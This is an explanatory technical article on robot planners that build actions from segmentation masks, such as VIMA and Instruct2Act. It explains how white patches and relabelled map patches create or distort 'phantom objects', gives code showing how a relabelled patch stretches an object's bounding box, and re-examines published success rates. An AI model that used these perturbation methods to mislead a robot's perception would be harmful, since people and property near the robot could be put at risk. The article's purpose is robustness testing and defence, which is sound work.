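# Phantom objects in segmentation maps and camera images: testing and protecting robot planners that rely on object masks

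## How a planner turns object masks into actions

A robot that picks things up from a table has to identify and locate them. Many robot policies do this directly from camera images. A *mask-based planner* chooses the robot's movements from a list of objects that another program has already cut out of the image. That program uses a *segmentation map*, which is an image of the same size in which each pixel holds the number of the object it belongs to rather than a colour. If the map is wrong, the list is wrong too, and the robot may reach for something that is not on the table.

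A *phantom object* is an object, or part of one, that appears in the planner's input but not in the scene. *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* (Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes two simple ways to make one. An attacker can fill a random rectangle of the colour picture with white (a *white patch*), or overwrite a random rectangle of the segmentation map with the number of an object already in the map (a *relabelled patch*). Neither method uses knowledge of the planner's internals. Wu and colleagues tested both in a simulator, among several other disturbances, on a planner called VIMA. Their revised version of 7 March 2025, renamed *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*, adds a second planner, Instruct2Act, and presents the phantom object less as an attack than as one of many small disturbances that a robot should withstand.

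### One picture and one map

Suppose a table holds a red block and a green bowl, and a robot is instructed to put the block into the bowl. A camera above the table produces an *RGB image*, which is an ordinary colour picture. In the VIMA training data, as listed in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, such an image is 128 pixels high and 256 wide, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The segmentation map has the same height and width but only one number per pixel, called an *object ID*. In this example, every table pixel holds 0, every block pixel 5 and every bowl pixel 6. The IDs are arbitrary, so a separate list has to pair 5 with the name "block". The VIMA data include such a list for the pictures in the instruction, with a name and a texture for each ID. The block's *object mask* is the set of pixels that hold 5.

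The mask also determines the object's *bounding box*, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the whole mask, and its *crop*, the part of the RGB image inside that rectangle. If the block covers a 20-pixel square centred 110 pixels from the left edge and 50 from the top, its box in VIMA's format is [110, 50, 20, 20], which lists centre x, centre y, height and width. VIMA then divides each number by its maximum possible value, which gives roughly [0.43, 0.39, 0.16, 0.08].

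The block's position comes from the map and its appearance from the camera image. The procedure does not ensure that the map and the image agree.

### From boxes and crops to a movement

*VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner whose instructions mix words with pictures. For the scene above, the instruction would be "Put [picture of the block] into [picture of the bowl]". The planner first converts the instruction into tokens, which are fixed-length vectors that a transformer (the kind of neural network behind large language models) can process. It converts the words using the tokenizer and word vectors of T5, an existing language model trained on large amounts of text.

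Pictures take more steps to process. For a picture of a whole scene, a detector returns a box and a crop for each object it finds. A small network turns the four numbers of the box into one vector. VIMA pads the crop to a square, resizes it to 32 by 32 pixels and passes it through a vision transformer, which returns a second vector. VIMA then joins the two vectors end to end and maps the result to the common length, which gives an *object token*. It processes a picture of a single object, like the block in the instruction, the same way but with a dummy box, because the object's position in that picture has no meaning.

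The vision transformer divides its input into squares of 16 pixels a side, so it receives each object, whatever its size, as four squares, which show little detail.

At every step, images of the table from a frontal camera and a top-down camera go through the same procedure. VIMA puts the object tokens in sequence, frontal view first, and adds a marker for the tool on the arm, either a suction cup or a spatula. Each step typically produces 3 to 8 object tokens. The planner does not use the object names that the detector predicts, and it has no token for the picture as a whole. The part of VIMA that chooses movements has no other view of the table, so it has no information about an object that the detector missed, and it receives a false detection in the same form as the block.

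That part is a transformer decoder, and its input is the history so far: the tokens of each observation, alternating with tokens for the actions already taken. Two kinds of layer alternate in it. In a cross-attention layer, the history draws on the instruction. The layer computes a query vector $q_i$ from each history token $i$, and a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$ from each instruction token $j$. For history token $i$ it then returns

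$$h_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

with $d$ for the length of the vectors. In words, the layer scores each history token against every instruction token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the instruction's values. Here the network can connect the block in the instruction with the block on the table. The self-attention layers in between let each history token draw on the ones before it, and a phantom object's token would take part in that exchange like any other.

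The planner's last output token becomes the action, which consists of two poses: where to pick and where to place or, with the spatula, where a push begins and ends. For each pose, separate output layers choose x from 50 bins, y from 100 bins and each of four rotation numbers from 50 bins. The workspace measures 0.5 by 1 metre, so each position bin is one centimetre wide. The action contains no object ID, so a tester can see where the arm went but cannot tell from it which object, if any, the planner took for the block.

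Jiang and colleagues trained VIMA by imitation on 650,000 successful demonstrations from scripted programs that had direct access to the simulator's state. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to each demonstrated action, given the instruction and the history. They also added occasional false detections to make the planner more tolerant of detector errors.

### Why objects and not raw pixels

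Jiang and colleagues compared object tokens with tokens made from the whole image, using versions of their largest model (200 million parameters) that differed only in how they turned images into tokens. One version cut the image into square patches, one compressed it to a few tokens, and one reduced it to a single token. All three did consistently worse than object tokens. They hypothesize, reasonably, that a model given pixels has to use part of its capacity to find the objects before it can decide anything about them. Compressing the list of objects to a fixed number of tokens also hurt performance significantly, even though that version used the same boxes, so it seems to matter that each object keeps its own token.

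The other argument for object tokens is that they need less training data. With a tenth of the demonstrations, VIMA outperformed the rival designs trained on all of them. To make the comparison fairer, Jiang and colleagues gave the pixel-based rivals a pre-trained image encoder and tuned it further on the same images used to train the detector. But tokens were not the only difference, since two of the rivals also lacked cross-attention to the instruction. The comparison also covers only models of 2 to 200 million parameters on one simulated benchmark. It supports object tokens for small models with limited data, but it is weak evidence about the much larger policies that laboratories now train on large collections of robot recordings.

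### Where the masks come from

VIMA's design leaves open who supplies the masks, and the choice decides which kind of false object can get in.

A simulator places every object itself, so it can output a perfect segmentation map, called *ground-truth segmentation*. The documentation of vimalabs' *VIMA-Bench*, the test suite that accompanies VIMA, lists RGB images and segmentation maps from both cameras, aligned pixel for pixel, as part of the default observation. By default, VIMA-Bench also hides the robot's arm from the RGB images so that the arm never blocks the view, which a real camera cannot do. Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on VIMA with these maps. Since the simulator does not compute the maps from the RGB image, adding a white patch to the image does not change the masks or boxes, and relabelling a patch of the map changes the boxes but not the image.

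A real robot has no such map and needs a model that finds objects in the image. For VIMA, Jiang and colleagues took Mask R-CNN, a standard detector that returns boxes and masks, and trained it further on 22,741 images of their tabletop scenes with 61,822 labelled objects. They favoured versions that missed few objects, even if those versions made more false detections. In clean simulated scenes like those the detector had trained on, the planner did only slightly worse with this detector than with perfect boxes from the simulator. With a detector, the box and the crop both depend on the RGB image, so a white patch could in principle produce a new box as well as a new crop. Because vimalabs released the detector along with the planner, a tester can run VIMA with either the detector or the simulator's boxes, and should report which.

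The third route needs no training on the robot's own scenes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruct2Act*, had a large language model write a short Python program for each instruction, and the program calls two general-purpose vision models. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) returns masks for everything in the top-view image that might be an object, without naming any of it. CLIP, a model that maps pictures and phrases to comparable vectors, then does the naming. The sequence runs as follows:

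1. A filter on grey levels reduces the effect of shadows, and a second operation fills small holes in the image.
2. SAM returns its masks. Clean-up steps then tidy small holes and gaps, drop masks of unreasonable size and remove duplicates.
3. The program cuts out a crop for each remaining mask, and CLIP turns each crop into a vector.
4. CLIP does the same for the phrase that describes the target, such as "the green and purple polka dot block", and the program looks for the crop that matches it best. If the instruction contains a picture of the target, the picture takes the place of the phrase.
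5. A fixed matrix converts the position of the chosen object into robot coordinates, and a limit keeps the result inside the workspace.

The clean-up in step 2 is needed because, as Huang and colleagues note, such models often give incomplete or incorrect results when they haven't been tuned to the task. It checks the size, shape and overlap of masks but not whether they cover real objects, so a false mask of plausible size would pass. In a simple pick-and-place task, Instruct2Act acts only on objects that match the instruction, so a phantom object would probably matter mainly when it is selected in the comparison in step 4 or hides something the robot needs. In VIMA, by contrast, every token on the list reaches the decoder, including any produced by a phantom object.

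### Robots that use masks now, and robots that do not

Systems newer than VIMA and Instruct2Act still use masks, though often for a narrower job. The policy in *MaskHarness-WAM* (2026), which runs on a real robot, takes camera images, the state of the robot's joints, a short instruction and one mask that marks the object to act on. A supervising program produces the mask at the start of each subtask, checks it visually and passes it to the policy, which then predicts a sequence of movements with no further segmentation. The policy still receives the full camera images, so the mask adds to them rather than replacing them, but a wrong mask that passes the check would stay in use until the next call.

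*Object-Centric Mobile Manipulation through SAM2-Guided Perception and Imitation Learning* (2025) relies on masks more directly. A person marks the object with a point in the first frame, and SAM2, a successor to SAM that tracks objects through video, updates the object's mask from then on. The system tracks the robot in the same way, reduces each mask to a single coordinate, and uses the vector from robot to object to weight several candidate movements. Extra pixels in the object's mask could change that vector.

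*SAM2Grasp* (2025) gives one reason for keeping masks in scenes where several objects are equally good to grasp. In the real-world trials, ACT, a widely used imitation policy that works from camera images, averaged 41.5% success, which the paper attributes to ambiguity about which object to take. SAM2Grasp addresses this by using a prompt to select one object for SAM2 and feeding SAM2's features of that object to the policy. Masks are also used in commercial software. PickNik's *Image Segmentation using Machine Learning*, part of the manual for its robot software MoveIt Pro, describes them as a step towards estimating an object's position and orientation, which the robot needs for grasping. PickNik also documents an example in which SAM3, a later model in the same family, finds objects from a text prompt or a cropped photo. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) has a section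 on masks and lists further systems. These sources show that masks are used in research and commercial products, but not what share of working robots depend on them.

Other policies, including the standard form of ACT and OpenVLA, take no masks. OpenVLA is an open-source *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Wu and colleagues write in the 2025 version of their paper that systems of this general type often include object segmentation, but OpenVLA takes only a camera image and an instruction. Such policies have no segmentation map in which a patch could be relabelled. A white patch would still appear in the camera image as a white rectangle, and only a test on the specific policy can show whether it treats the rectangle as an object.

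## Inserting a false object and tracing what the planner receives

In the set-up Wu and colleagues describe, the white patch adds nothing to VIMA's list of objects, and the relabelled patch probably distorts or removes objects already on it, although they call both patches "object addition". VIMA takes an object's position from the segmentation map and its appearance from the RGB image, so changing only one of them produces a token that is partly right.

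### The two procedures

In the June 2024 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues start both procedures by choosing a random rectangle whose height and width are each 0.1 to 0.3 times those of the image, so it covers between 1% and 9% of the area. On VIMA's images, that is roughly 13 to 38 rows and 26 to 77 columns. They then fill the rectangle with white in the RGB image or with a random object ID in the segmentation map.

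Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to determine which IDs the random draw can return and whether the patch goes into the top-down map, the frontal map or both. For the ID, the appendix with the settings specifies only "a random object ID", while the main text specifies one that already exists in the map. The main text is probably the better guide because it is more specific and the appendix contains at least one copying mistake, repeating the description of the noise disturbance under the colour filter. Neither specifies which map receives the patch. Wu, Xian and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, the code release for an earlier version of the paper, that they made the necessary changes inside VIMA's own code, so the changed files should answer both questions.

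### How a relabelled patch stretches one object and erases others

Write $S(r,c)$ for the ID stored at row $r$ and column $c$ of the map, and $M_k$ for the object mask of ID $k$, which is the set of pixels where $S(r,c)=k$. Filling a patch $P$ with the ID $k$ changes the masks to

$$M_k' = M_k \cup P, \qquad M_j' = M_j \setminus P \quad \text{for every other ID } j.$$

Object $k$ gains all the pixels of the patch, and every other object loses any pixels the patch covers. If $k$ was already in the map, no new mask appears, so the number of masks stays the same or falls.

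The effect on the object tokens depends on how the program turns a mask into a bounding box. The usual rule takes the smallest and largest row and column among all pixels with the same ID, without checking whether those pixels touch. The new box therefore contains both the real object and the patch, however far apart they are. A tester should confirm that VIMA's code follows this rule before relying on the numbers below. The demonstration script released by vimalabs, `scripts/example.py`, is a sensible place to start.

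Suppose the red block from the earlier example, object 5, now fills columns 40–59 and rows 50–69 of the map, counting from zero. That makes 400 pixels. A patch with the ID 5 fills columns 180–219 and rows 20–44, which makes 1,000 pixels or about 3% of the map. This short program computes the box before and after, as centre x, centre y, height and width:

```python
import numpy as np

def box(seg, k):
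    rows, cols = np.nonzero(seg == k)
    if rows.size == 0:
        return None                      # object k has vanished
    top, bottom = rows.min(), rows.max()
    left, right = cols.min(), cols.max()
    return ((left + right) / 2, (top + bottom) / 2,
            bottom - top + 1, right - left + 1)

seg = np.zeros((128, 256), dtype=np.uint8)
seg[50:70, 40:60] = 5                    # the block
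print(box(seg, 5))                       # 49.5, 59.5, 20, 20
seg[20:45, 180:220] = 5                  # the relabelled patch
print(box(seg, 5))                       # 129.5, 44.5, 50, 180
```

The centre of the box moves from (49.5, 59.5) to (129.5, 44.5), a point on bare table about 70 columns from the block and 50 from the patch. If the top-down image covered exactly the one-metre length of the workspace, the 80-column sideways shift would be 31 centimetres. After VIMA divides each number by its maximum, the block's box changes from [0.19, 0.46, 0.16, 0.08] to [0.51, 0.35, 0.39, 0.70].

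The block's appearance in the crop also changes, although the RGB image does not. The crop now measures 180 by 50 pixels, and the block fills 4.4% of it. The patch covers another 11%, but that area still looks like table in the RGB image. VIMA then pads the crop to 180 by 180 pixels and shrinks it to 32 by 32. The block previously filled this small picture, but now it is less than 4 pixels across and takes up 1.2% of the area, while padding takes up 72%. It seems unlikely that the vision transformer could still extract "red block" from this, but only a test on the trained network can settle that.

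A patch of the same size does much less harm close to the block. If it fills columns 60–99 and rows 50–74, right beside the block, the centre moves by only 20 columns and 2.5 rows, and the block still fills 27% of its crop. A patch that is entirely inside the object's existing box does not change the object's token, because neither the box nor the RGB image changes.

Erasing is less predictable. Suppose the green bowl, object 6, has a mask 24 pixels square (a real mask would be round, but a square simplifies the arithmetic), and the patch stays at columns 180–219 and rows 20–44.

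- With the bowl at columns 170–193 and rows 30–53, the patch covers one corner and takes more than a third of the mask. The remaining pixels still reach all four edges of the box, so the bowl's token does not change at all.
- With the bowl at the same columns but rows 21–44, the patch covers its whole height. Only a strip 10 pixels wide keeps the ID 6, and the bowl's box and crop shrink to that strip.
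- With the bowl at columns 185–208 and rows 21–44, the patch covers all of it. No pixel holds the ID 6 any more, so the bowl has no box and no token from this view.

In the last case, the bowl is still visible in the RGB image and lies inside the stretched box of object 5. The crop that should show the block then also shows the bowl, which appears slightly larger than the block.

Because the ID is random, repeated runs of the same test mix different errors. The patch may stretch the object the robot should pick up, the container, or an object irrelevant to the task. On a table with four objects, two of which matter for the task, half of the draws would stretch an irrelevant object. If the draw can also return the table's ID, a patch with that ID stretches no listed object and can only erase parts of objects. A success rate averaged over such runs is a poor measure of what happens when the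 patch stretches the target.

### Two camera views and other box rules

VIMA describes each object once per camera. Bai's seminar slides, *Multi-modal Robotic Perception with VIMA* (2023), list a separate crop and box for each object in each view of the instruction's pictures. The same holds for images of the table.

A patch in the top-down map alone would therefore leave the block's frontal token intact. The planner would receive one token with the block's true position and another that places its centre on bare table. Nothing in the design ensures that the network uses the correct token, but the correct information is at least available to it. That information would be missing if patches stretched the block in both views, so a tester should treat patching one view and patching both as separate conditions.

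Scipy Lecture Notes' *Find the bounding box of an object*, a tutorial for a Python library, uses a different box rule. It numbers the connected pieces of a mask, deletes the small ones and computes the box of what remains. This kind of rule prevents a distant patch from stretching the box, but it can discard the object instead. In the example, the patch has 1,000 pixels and the block 400, so a program that kept only the largest piece would keep the patch and discard the block. The block's box would move to columns 180–219 and rows 20–44, and its crop would show only table. (The tutorial deletes pieces of fewer than 1,000 pixels, so with its own settings the patch would just survive.) The rule helps only when the patch is smaller than the object. Wu and colleagues allow patches from a little over 300 pixels to nearly 3,000, so the patch would usually be larger than an object the size of this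 block.

A program could also make a separate box for every connected piece. A patch with the ID 5 would then add an object, since the planner would receive one token for the block and another for the patch. A few lines of code between the map and the planner therefore determine whether a relabelled patch stretches, replaces or adds an object, and a report of such a test should include those lines.

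### A patch with an unused ID

VIMA's map stores each ID as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a scene with a handful of objects leaves most of these numbers unused. If the patch in the example holds 9, which no object uses, then 9 has its own mask, with its centre at (199.5, 32), a height of 25 and a width of 40. The block keeps its correct box and crop. Anything under the patch still loses pixels.

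Whether the planner receives a token for object 9 depends on where the program gets its list of IDs. If it collects every value in the map, it will find 9, compute a box and cut out a crop that shows bare table. If it works from a separate list of known objects, it will skip 9, so an unused ID can only erase the parts of known objects that it overwrites. TensorFlow's catalogue shows that VIMA's data contain such a list for every observation and for the instruction.

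VIMA may cope better with an added object than with a stretched one, because its training included false objects. Jiang and colleagues gave each training observation a 5% chance of containing one false object, and never added more than one. They drew a random box for it and added the corresponding crop. A patch with an unused ID produces almost the same input, a plausible box around no particular object. Jiang and colleagues credit this training for the small difference in performance between VIMA with a detector and VIMA with perfect boxes.

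The preparation is limited because false objects were sampled independently at each step. Only about one in 400 pairs of consecutive steps had a false object in both, and the two were seldom in the same place. A patch that stays put while the robot carries out a multi-step task would be less familiar.

This training added false objects but did not damage the tokens of real ones, so it included nothing like stretching. It may even make VIMA handle stretching worse. A stretched token, with a large box and a crop that shows mostly table, looks a lot like the token of an injected false object. If VIMA learned to ignore such tokens, it would ignore the only top-down token that describes the block. This hypothesis is easy to test by running the same scenes twice with the same rectangles, once with the target's ID and once with an unused ID. The rectangles must cover no other object in either run.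 If the hypothesis is right, using the target's ID should do clearly more harm.

### What a white patch changes

When the masks come from the simulator, a white patch in the RGB image does not change the list of objects or their boxes. It can only change the crops it overlaps. A white patch covering the example's rectangle (columns 180–219, rows 20–44) does not overlap the block. If it also misses every other object's box, VIMA receives the same tokens as it would without the patch, so the patch cannot influence the robot.

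A rectangle of this size, placed uniformly at random inside the image, misses the block's box about 88% of the time. When it covers the block entirely, the list still contains no extra object, but the planner receives the block's correct position with a plain white crop, so it may fail to match the crop with the picture of the block in the instruction.

Wu and colleagues describe the white patch as "creating the illusion of an extra object". A person looking at the picture might see one, but the patch cannot add an object to VIMA's input when the masks come from the simulator. A small drop in success rate under white patches therefore would not show that VIMA can ignore a false white object, because it usually did not receive one.

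A measure of image similarity can also mislead here. Wu and colleagues compared observations with and without each disturbance using SSIM, a score of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. In their main experiment, it was about 0.95 for white patches and at least 0.998 for relabelled ones, even though the relabelled patch is the one that can move an object's box across the table. Such a high score is expected if SSIM compares RGB images, since relabelling does not change them.

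If a segmenter such as Mask R-CNN or SAM instead computes the masks from the altered RGB image, it may detect the white rectangle as an object. The planner then receives a new token with an accurate box and a white crop. The segmenter may also miss the rectangle, merge it with a neighbouring object or fail to detect an object that the rectangle partly hides. Wu and colleagues suggest that anomalies in the RGB image pose a greater threat to systems without automated segmentation. But their experiments in this version used the simulator's maps, so they did not test whether a segmenter would detect a white patch as an object.

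The table below compares the cases when only the block and the bowl are on the tabletop. The patch is in the same place as before, except in cases listed as having it over the block. Boxes follow the usual rule, and the counts are for the top-down view.

| Change to the input | Objects on the list | Block's box | Block's crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Correct | Block fills it |
| Patch with ID 5, on bare table | 2 | Centre 80 columns off | Block fills 4.4% |
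| Patch with ID 5, over the whole bowl | 1 | Centre 80 columns off | Small block and small bowl |
| Patch with unused ID, on bare table; program reads IDs from the map | 3 | Correct | Unchanged |
| Patch with unused ID, on bare table; program uses a fixed list | 2 | Correct | Unchanged |
| White patch on bare table, simulator masks | 2 | Correct | Unchanged |
| White patch over the whole block, simulator masks | 2 | Correct | Plain white |
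| White patch on bare table; segmenter reports it as an object | 3 | Correct, if the segmenter still finds the block | Unchanged, on the same condition |

A check that only counts objects would miss the patch with ID 5 on bare table, because the count stays at two. Finding it requires comparing the map with the RGB image or with the object's expected size.

### A published failure

Wu and colleagues show one failed run with a relabelled patch, from VIMA-Bench's simple pick-and-place task at the level where objects and textures are new to the planner. The instruction was "Put the green and purple stripe letter R into the red pallet." The robot picked up the wrong object and put it in the correct place, though it had succeeded in an undisturbed run with the same instruction. Their project page also pairs demonstrations of undisturbed runs with ones under relabelled patches.

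The robot picked the wrong object but placed it correctly, which suggests that the pallet's token survived and the choice of object went wrong. Stretching would explain this. If the patch carried the letter's ID, the letter's crop would have shrunk to a speck, and another object on the table might have become the better match. But the patch could equally have erased the letter, or stretched another object's box over it so that the other object's crop contained the letter's picture. The published description gives neither the patch's ID nor the rectangle's position, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. A tester can find out by saving the ID, the rectangle, the camera view and every box and crop before and after the change.

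Wu and colleagues also show a failure in which they shifted the whole image slightly, and the robot picked up the correct object but put it in the wrong place. This example and the relabelling one are single runs chosen as illustrations, so they cannot establish that relabelling typically causes picking errors and shifting the image typically causes placement errors.

VIMA-Bench counts the run with the letter R as a failure because the specified object has to end up in the container. On a real robot, the same error could be harder to notice. The arm would still deliver something to the pallet, so a monitor that checked only whether an object had reached the right place would record a success.

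## Measuring the damage to task success

In the June 2024 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues report that relabelling a patch of the segmentation map lowered VIMA's success rate by about 24 percentage points on average, while a white patch in the RGB image lowered it by about 5 points. The gap is far too large to be chance and is consistent with how VIMA builds its object tokens. However, several other numbers in the paper fail verification, and the March 2025 version merges the two patches into a single row, so citations of the experiment should specify the version.

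### Four tasks, 150 episodes each

Wu and colleagues ran VIMA on four tasks from VIMA-Bench, with 150 episodes for each combination of task and disturbance. The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the robot completes its task.

- *Visual Manipulation* is the pick-and-place task from the earlier examples, in which the robot puts a given object into a given container.
- In *Scene Understanding*, the instruction includes a picture of a whole scene and asks for the object with a certain texture in it. The robot has to find that object on the table and put it into the right container.
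- *Sweep without Exceeding* uses the spatula. The robot pushes a stated number of objects into a three-sided area without crossing a line, and leaves alone other objects of the same shape but a different colour.
- In *Pick in order then Restore*, the robot moves one object through one or more containers in a given order and then returns it to where it started.

The main results are for the easiest level of VIMA-Bench, where VIMA has seen the objects and instructions in training and only the positions are new. The table gives success rates in percent and drops in success in percentage points. The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the published rates and the 150 episodes using Newcombe's method, which also works for rates close to 100%.

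| Task | No patch | Relabelled patch | White patch | Fall, relabelled | Fall, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Manipulation | 98.7 | 68.0 | 96.7 | 30.7 (23 to 39) | 2.0 (−2 to 6) |
| Scene Understanding | 100.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 23.3 (17 to 31) | 0.0 (−2 to 2) |
| Sweep without Exceeding | 94.7 | 82.7 | 92.0 | 12.0 (5 to 19) | 2.7 (−3 to 9) |
| Pick in order then Restore | 48.0 | 17.3 | 34.0 | 30.7 (20 to 40) | 14.0 (3 to 25) |
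| Mean | 85.4 | 61.2 | 80.7 | 24.2 | 4.7 |

Relabelling clearly reduced success in every task. The white patch caused no harm detectable in 150 episodes in the first three tasks, as we would expect if it usually missed every object's box. About three quarters of the patch's average effect comes from the fourth task.

The intervals are wide because 150 episodes is a small sample for a success rate. The standard error of a rate $p$ measured over $n$ episodes is

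$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a true rate of 50%, 150 episodes give a standard error of 4.1 points, so the measured rate can be 8 points too high or too low. At a true rate of 95%, that margin shrinks to about 3.5 points. The difference between two measured rates is subject to the error in both. These margins reflect only the chance involved in which scenes and patches came up, not the possibility that another training run of VIMA might have reacted differently.

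The average fall also understates the harm a patch can do when it stretches an object the task involves, because the IDs were random and some patches stretched other objects. For example, if half of the patches in Visual Manipulation were harmless for this reason, the other half must have lowered success by about 61 points on average to produce the published fall of 30.7 points. The true share of harmless patches is unknown.

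### Why the multi-step task suffered most

Relabelling lowered VIMA's success rate by 30.7 percentage points on both Visual Manipulation and Pick in order then Restore. The relative loss was much larger on Pick in order then Restore, where VIMA started at 48% and lost almost two thirds of its successes, compared with less than a third on the simpler Visual Manipulation task.

The number of moves may be enough to explain this. With a relabelled patch, VIMA kept 69% of its successes in a task that normally needs one move. If a patch did the same damage independently in each of three moves (two containers and the return), VIMA would keep 0.69³, or 33%, of its successes. Its success rate would then fall from 48% to about 16%, close to the measured 17.3%. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the number of moves varies with the instruction and the moves are unlikely to be independent.

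In the March 2025 version, Wu and colleagues make a more general argument that errors build up with length. Suppose the planner makes a mistake with probability $\delta$ at each step of a task with $T$ steps, and that a first mistake takes the robot into situations it was not trained for, so that every later step may be wrong too. Their bound is

$$\Delta \le \delta T + (1-\delta)\bigl(\delta(T-1) + (1-\delta)\cdots\bigr) \approx O(\delta T^2).$$

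The first term covers a mistake at the first step, which can spoil all $T$ steps, the second covers a mistake at the second step, which can spoil the remaining $T-1$, and so on. For small $\delta$ the sum is about $\delta T(T+1)/2$, so doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the bound. Because $\Delta$ can exceed 1, it makes more sense as an expected number of wrong steps than as a probability, which is what Wu and colleagues call it. It is also a worst case, since a robot that misses an object can sometimes try again.

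Length alone does not explain the white patches' effect, however. VIMA kept 98% of its Visual Manipulation successes under white patches, so three such moves would lower the longer task's success rate from 48% to about 45%, but the measured rate was 34%. White patches also lowered this task's success rate at the next difficulty level, where familiar objects and textures appear in new combinations, from 39.3% to 28.0%, so the effect is probably real.

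Other changes to the image's colours also hurt the longer task. Blurring brought the success rate down to 29.3%, noise to 17.3% and a colour filter to 14.7%, while each of these changes lowered the rate on Visual Manipulation by less than two points. The longer task seems to depend more on what the crops look like, perhaps because VIMA has to recognise the same object again after every move. A patch is also more likely to cover something important when the task involves several containers.

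The same task provides little information at the hardest level that Wu and colleagues used, where VIMA faced objects and textures absent from its training data. VIMA completed 9 of 150 undisturbed episodes (6.0%), 2 with relabelled patches and 5 with white ones. Because it almost always failed even without disturbance, a small drop in success at this level is not evidence of robustness.

### Errors in the published averages

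The text of the June 2024 version gives the average fall under object addition, the paper's name for the two patches together, as 8.5 points, but the rates in its table give 14.4, the mean of 24.2 and 4.7. The abstract's figure for all visual disturbances, an average fall of 29.1 points over nine disturbances and four tasks, confirms 14.4. If object addition contributed only 8.5, that average would be 27.8. The correct single figure for the two patches is therefore 14.4, although the separate figures are far more useful.

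A second problem affects the harder levels. For Visual Manipulation, the results for both patches are the same with new combinations of objects as with entirely new objects, down to the last digit:

| Level and disturbance | SSIM | Action similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations, relabelled | 0.998 | 0.786 | 66.0 |
| New objects, relabelled | 0.998 | 0.786 | 66.0 |
| New combinations, white | 0.950 | 0.994 | 96.7 |
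| New objects, white | 0.950 | 0.994 | 96.7 |

The six matching values are much more likely to come from a copying error than from separate runs. The rows probably belong to the level with new combinations, because the undisturbed rate there is also 96.7%. At the level with new objects the undisturbed rate is 95.0%, so the table shows VIMA doing slightly better with a white patch than without one. For the two patches in Visual Manipulation, the table cannot support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the level of difficulty makes little difference to how vulnerable VIMA is to visual disturbances.

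The 95.0% baseline doesn't match any whole number of successes in 150 episodes, since 142 successes give 94.7% and 143 give 95.3%. It would fit 19 successes out of 20, or 95 out of 100. Either the baseline came from a different number of episodes or someone rounded it by hand.

None of this touches the main table, where every rate matches a whole number of successes out of 150.

### Two similarity scores that do not track the damage

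Besides the success rate, Wu and colleagues report two scores that compare pairs of runs. The first is SSIM, which measures image similarity. The second is *action similarity*, the cosine similarity between the vectors that represent the planner's action with and without the disturbance. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

Neither score reliably predicts failure, though both take less compute than a full set of episodes. For Visual Manipulation with new combinations of objects, noise reduced SSIM to 0.058, which means almost no structural similarity, but VIMA still succeeded in 96.0% of episodes. The relabelled patch left SSIM at 0.998 but reduced success to 66.0%. The high SSIM also doesn't show that the attack is hard to detect, because a program that looks at the map might find the patch at once, even though a person watching the camera picture would see no sign of it.

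Action similarity can stay high even when the robot usually fails the task. It does separate the relabelled patch (0.786) from the white one (0.994), but a disturbance labelled "Heuristic" in the same table also scores 0.994, and VIMA's success rate under it is 5.3%. In Pick in order then Restore, relabelling more than halved the success rate while action similarity stayed at 0.951. One explanation is that an error of a few centimetres is enough to make a gripper miss, and a change that small may barely alter the vector's direction. A tester would learn more from the distance in centimetres between the planned pick point and the target.

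### Why a two-degree rotation did more harm than either patch

Small geometric changes to the image were far more destructive than the patches. In Visual Manipulation with new combinations of objects, where the undisturbed rate was 96.7%, Wu and colleagues measured these success rates:

| Disturbance | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 5% of the image size along each axis | 86.0 |
| Relabelled patch | 10% to 30% of height and width | 66.0 |
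| Crop and resize | 2% of the image size at the edges | 16.7 |
| Rotation | between −2 and 2 degrees | 14.0 |
| Corner distortion | corners moved within the same 2% border | 14.0 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the harm to the changed positions of objects, which makes sense for a planner that takes positions from the image. But this doesn't explain why the shift did the least damage in the table, since it moves objects farther than the rotation does. On an image of 128 by 256 pixels, the shift moves every pixel by up to 13 columns and 6 rows, while a two-degree rotation moves the corners by about 5 pixels and everything else by less.

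Another possible explanation would make these results relevant to phantom objects. Rotating, resizing and warping an image require the program to compute new pixel values between the old ones, and some image libraries do this by blending neighbouring values. Blending smooths the edges in a photograph but gives wrong IDs in a segmentation map. On the border between the table (0) and the green bowl (6), for example, it can produce a 5, which is the red block's ID. A few such pixels around the bowl's rim would stretch the block's box to the bowl, just as a relabelled patch would. A shift by whole pixels needs no blending, so it would avoid the problem.

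This is only one hypothesis. Wu and colleagues may, for example, have applied some of the changes to the RGB image alone and others to the map as well. Checking the released code should settle the question, and so would repeating the rotation with nearest-neighbour resampling, which copies existing IDs and never creates new ones. If success recovers, false pixels in the map caused most of the damage and the rotation itself caused very little. Until someone checks, the rotation results are weak evidence that a slightly crooked camera would make a robot fail.

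### Three versions of one experiment

Wu and colleagues published other figures on relabelled patches both before and after those above. *On the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, an earlier version from 2024, reports tests of VIMA on Visual Manipulation, Scene Understanding and a third task, Rearrange, in which the robot moves objects to match a picture. Relabelled patches reduced success much more in that version, from 100% to 50.7% in Visual Manipulation, from 100% to 53.3% in Scene Understanding and from 99.3% to 15.3% in Rearrange. With white patches, the success rate in every task was the same as in the undisturbed run.

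For the two tasks that both versions include, the rates under relabelling differ by 17 and 23 points, more than chance would plausibly produce with 150 episodes. The procedure must have changed, perhaps in the patches or the number of attempts allowed (five in the earlier version). The two sets of results should therefore not be pooled, and the claim that relabelling halves VIMA's success holds in only one version. In both versions, relabelling is much worse for VIMA than painting the image white.

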